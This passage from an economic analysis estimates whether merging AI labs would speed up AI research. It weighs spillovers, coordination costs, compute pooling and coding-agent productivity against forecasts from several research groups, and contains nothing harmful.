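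In this estimate, better steering adds as much as all the merger's other benefits combined, but it is also one of the least certain parts. If the merged lab needed 200 people to set directions instead of 100, the multiplier would fall to about 1.14, and a coordination loss of 30% would be enough to cancel the gain.

### How long the merged lab would take to catch up

Suppose research slows by 30% for the first nine months, while staff move to common systems, and then runs 26% faster than before the merger. The merged lab loses 0.3 × 0.75 years, or about 2.7 months of ordinary progress. After that it gains an extra 0.26 years of progress every year, so it needs another ten months to catch up with where one of the separate labs would have been. This happens about 1.6 years after the merger. At the end of the second year, the merged lab is only about five weeks ahead.

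Even a small permanent coordination cost considerably delays the point at which the merged lab catches up. If the cost is 10% of output, the merged lab runs 14% faster after the first nine months and catches up after 2.4 years. If it is 15%, catching up takes 3.7 years.

The date doesn't depend on how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the standard research equation, the quality of a lab's methods depends only on where it started and how much research it has done since, so two labs that start from the same point are level once they have done equal amounts of research. Growth in research effort does change the date, because a lab then does more research in later months, when the merged lab is faster. Suppose research effort would have tripled every year with or without the merger, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent years. At λ = 0.5, the effect of that effort grows each year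 by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and the merged lab draws level after about 16 months instead of 19.

The other labs' existing secrets could also help. If access to them immediately gave the merged lab more than 2.7 months of progress, it would never fall behind. That is easy to imagine for labs with very different methods, though staff would have to understand and adapt those methods while also changing systems.

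### Staff alone, or staff and chips

The estimate so far assumes that researchers keep their chips when they join the merged lab. The AI Futures Project's model has separate exponents for coding labour and research compute, so we can also estimate the effect of a merger that adds only people. If we assume that labour and compute have equal weights and that labs learn nothing from each other, pooling staff alone gives about 1.4 times one lab's pace, pooling chips alone gives 1.5 times, and pooling both gives 2.2 times.

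Redwood Research's post uses a simpler formula that multiplies labour to the power 0.55 by compute to the power 0.45. The post measures labour by how many times faster everyone works, and says that having that many times more people is much less useful. At λ = 0.5, four times the staff equals everyone working twice as fast. The post also describes labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible, with the two exponents still summing to 1.

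A third model comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the exponents on labour and compute add up to between 0.8 and 1, and labour's exponent makes up between 12% and 35% of that sum. Both ranges are educated guesses.

| Model | Pace with four times the staff and the same chips | Pace with four times the staff and four times the chips |
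|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, with equal weights | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Redwood Research | 1.5 (range 1.2 to 1.6) | 2.7 (range 2.5 to 3.2) |
| METR | 1.1 to 1.6 | 3.0 to 4.0 |

The models give similarly small gains from pooling staff alone. Their estimates for pooling both differ more, mainly because METR's model applies a smaller penalty to running many experiments at once and Redwood Research's applies none. Redwood Research's post leaves the penalty out because its author doubts that it makes much difference.

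If they are right, a λ of 0.5 is too low for a merger that pools chips as well as people. The last column corresponds to a λ of about 0.57 in the AI Futures Project's model, 0.72 in Redwood Research's formula and 0.8 to 1 in METR's. At λ = 0.8 and a spillover share of 0.5, the merged lab would be 46% faster, and a coordination cost of 31% would cancel the gain. These exponents are a good reason to take the table's λ = 0.7 column seriously, although the forecasters chose most of them by judgement.

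The table leaves out spillovers, which are the findings a lab picks up from its rivals' work. Including them makes a merger that adds staff but no chips for experiments look much worse. Suppose the merged lab uses three quarters of the pooled research chips for one enormous training run, leaving as many for experiments as a single lab had before. With a spillover share of 0.5, under the AI Futures Project's parameters, a separate lab works at 1.69 times the pace of an isolated one, while the merged lab reaches only 1.40 times that pace. The merger therefore makes research 17% slower, even with no coordination costs. If the merged lab kept all the chips for experiments, research would be 31% faster than before the merger.

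Merging staff without adding chips for experiments slows research if the spillover share is above about 0.27, which is just below the plausible range. The loss might be smaller in practice, because the AI Futures Project expects labs with abundant labour to shift towards research that needs fewer chips.

### How a merger compares with ordinary growth

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, writes that compute is tripling every year. At that rate, a lab that stayed separate would have four times as many chips after about 15 months. A merged lab would have that many at once and could keep growing from there, but merging would not permanently speed up its growth, so its lead in chips would be about 15 months.

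Coding agents may already have added as much labour as a merger would. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day into its codebase as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and agents help with nothing else, a standard production function implies that each researcher gets √8, or about 2.8, times as much done. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5, because agents probably speed up unimportant code the most. The figure could be lower still if agents write more verbose code. Redwood Research, in a post discussing Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, guessed only 1.55.

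At λ = 0.5, quadrupling the staff gives a factor of 2, which is between those two estimates. Merging would add to the gain from agents, since the merged staff would also have them. But a lab that wants more research labour can get it from better agents without reconciling four codebases.

Labour from either source has a limited effect on overall progress. A Redwood Research post estimates that everyone at a lab would have to work about 5.3 times faster to double the pace of AI progress. At λ = 0.5, having 28 times as many people would have the same effect.

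### What the formula leaves out

**Having fewer independent attempts** makes a merger worse than the formula suggests. The estimated loss to the field was zero to 15% of its research output, and a 15% loss would cut the 26% gain to about 8%. The true reduction is probably smaller, since a separate lab would have learned only some of what the others discovered by trying ideas a single leadership would reject.

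**Weaker competition** also counts against merging if it leads the owner to spend less. With a spillover share of 0.5, cutting the merged lab's staff and chips by 37.5% would leave it with 2.5 labs' worth of research, the same amount each separate lab could use before. This would erase the gain for any value of λ. Even an owner who kept the full budget might not want to go at full speed. Forethought observes that a country with a bigger lead has more room to slow down later.

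**Unequal labs** gain different amounts from a merger. If the leader is twice the size of each of the other three, the merged lab has as much research as five of the smaller labs. With a spillover share of 0.5, the leader already had access to 3.5 labs' worth and each smaller lab to three, so at λ = 0.5 the leader gains about 20% and each smaller lab 29%. Forecasts and national policy usually concern the leader, so assuming equal labs somewhat overstates the benefit of a merger.

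**Duplicated work**, by contrast, raises the estimated gain from merging. The formula treats a rival's findings as equally useful whether or not the lab has already made them. In the example with 100 projects, many of the rivals' findings are repeats, so at a spillover share of 0.5 the merged lab can use about 2.1 times as many findings as a separate lab, compared with 1.6 times in the formula at λ = 1.

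Whether the formula holds also depends on why returns diminish. It assumes that researchers get in each other's way equally whether or not they share an employer, which is reasonable if good ideas are scarce. But crowding may happen mostly inside each company, for example because colleagues wait for the same approvals. If so, findings from separate labs would add up. A separate lab could use 2.5 labs' worth of findings, while the merged lab would make only 4^0.5, or two. Merging would slow research by 20%, a figure that already includes most of the coordination cost.

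### Which quantities decide the answer

The next table starts from a spillover share of 0.5, a λ of 0.5, a coordination cost of 25% and a steering multiplier of 1.14. With these values, the merged lab is about 8% faster than one of the separate labs. Each row changes only one of the values.

| Quantity | Least favourable value | Change in pace | Most favourable value | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
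| Coordination cost | 40% | −14% | 10% | +29% |
| Spillover share | 0.7 | −3% | 0.3 | +24% |
| Steering multiplier | 1 | −5% | 1.27 | +20% |
| Returns exponent (λ) | 0.4 | +3% | 0.7 | +18% |

The merged lab is 34% slower with all four inputs at their least favourable values and 92% faster with all four at their most favourable.

The coordination cost matters most in determining whether the merger speeds up or slows down research, but the spillover share and the quality of steering can also change the answer. The returns exponent (λ), which forecasters have argued about most, matters less here because it mainly changes the size of an existing gain. It can still decide a close case. If steering doesn't improve, for example, the merged lab would be 9% slower at λ = 0.4 and 4% faster at λ = 0.7.

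How the merged lab uses its chips matters at least as much as anything in the table. In the AI Futures Project's model, with a spillover share of 0.5, merging produced a gain of 31% when the lab kept all the pooled research chips for experiments, but a loss of 17% when it kept only a quarter of them. Unlike the other quantities, the share kept for experiments is largely up to the lab's management.

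Whether the merger speeds up or slows down research also depends on what the merged lab is compared with. For the field as a whole, s is effectively 1, because the field's total already includes every lab's findings. A merger can then speed up research only by avoiding duplicated work or choosing better experiments. If it improved steering by the full 27% but avoided no duplicated work, a coordination cost above 21% would slow the field down.

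Labs could easily provide some of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models, which would show how much merging staff alone could add. Those figures wouldn't show the spillover share or the coordination cost. Someone with access to two labs' internal records could estimate the spillover share by checking how many of one lab's useful findings the other already had, and how long the second lab took to get them.
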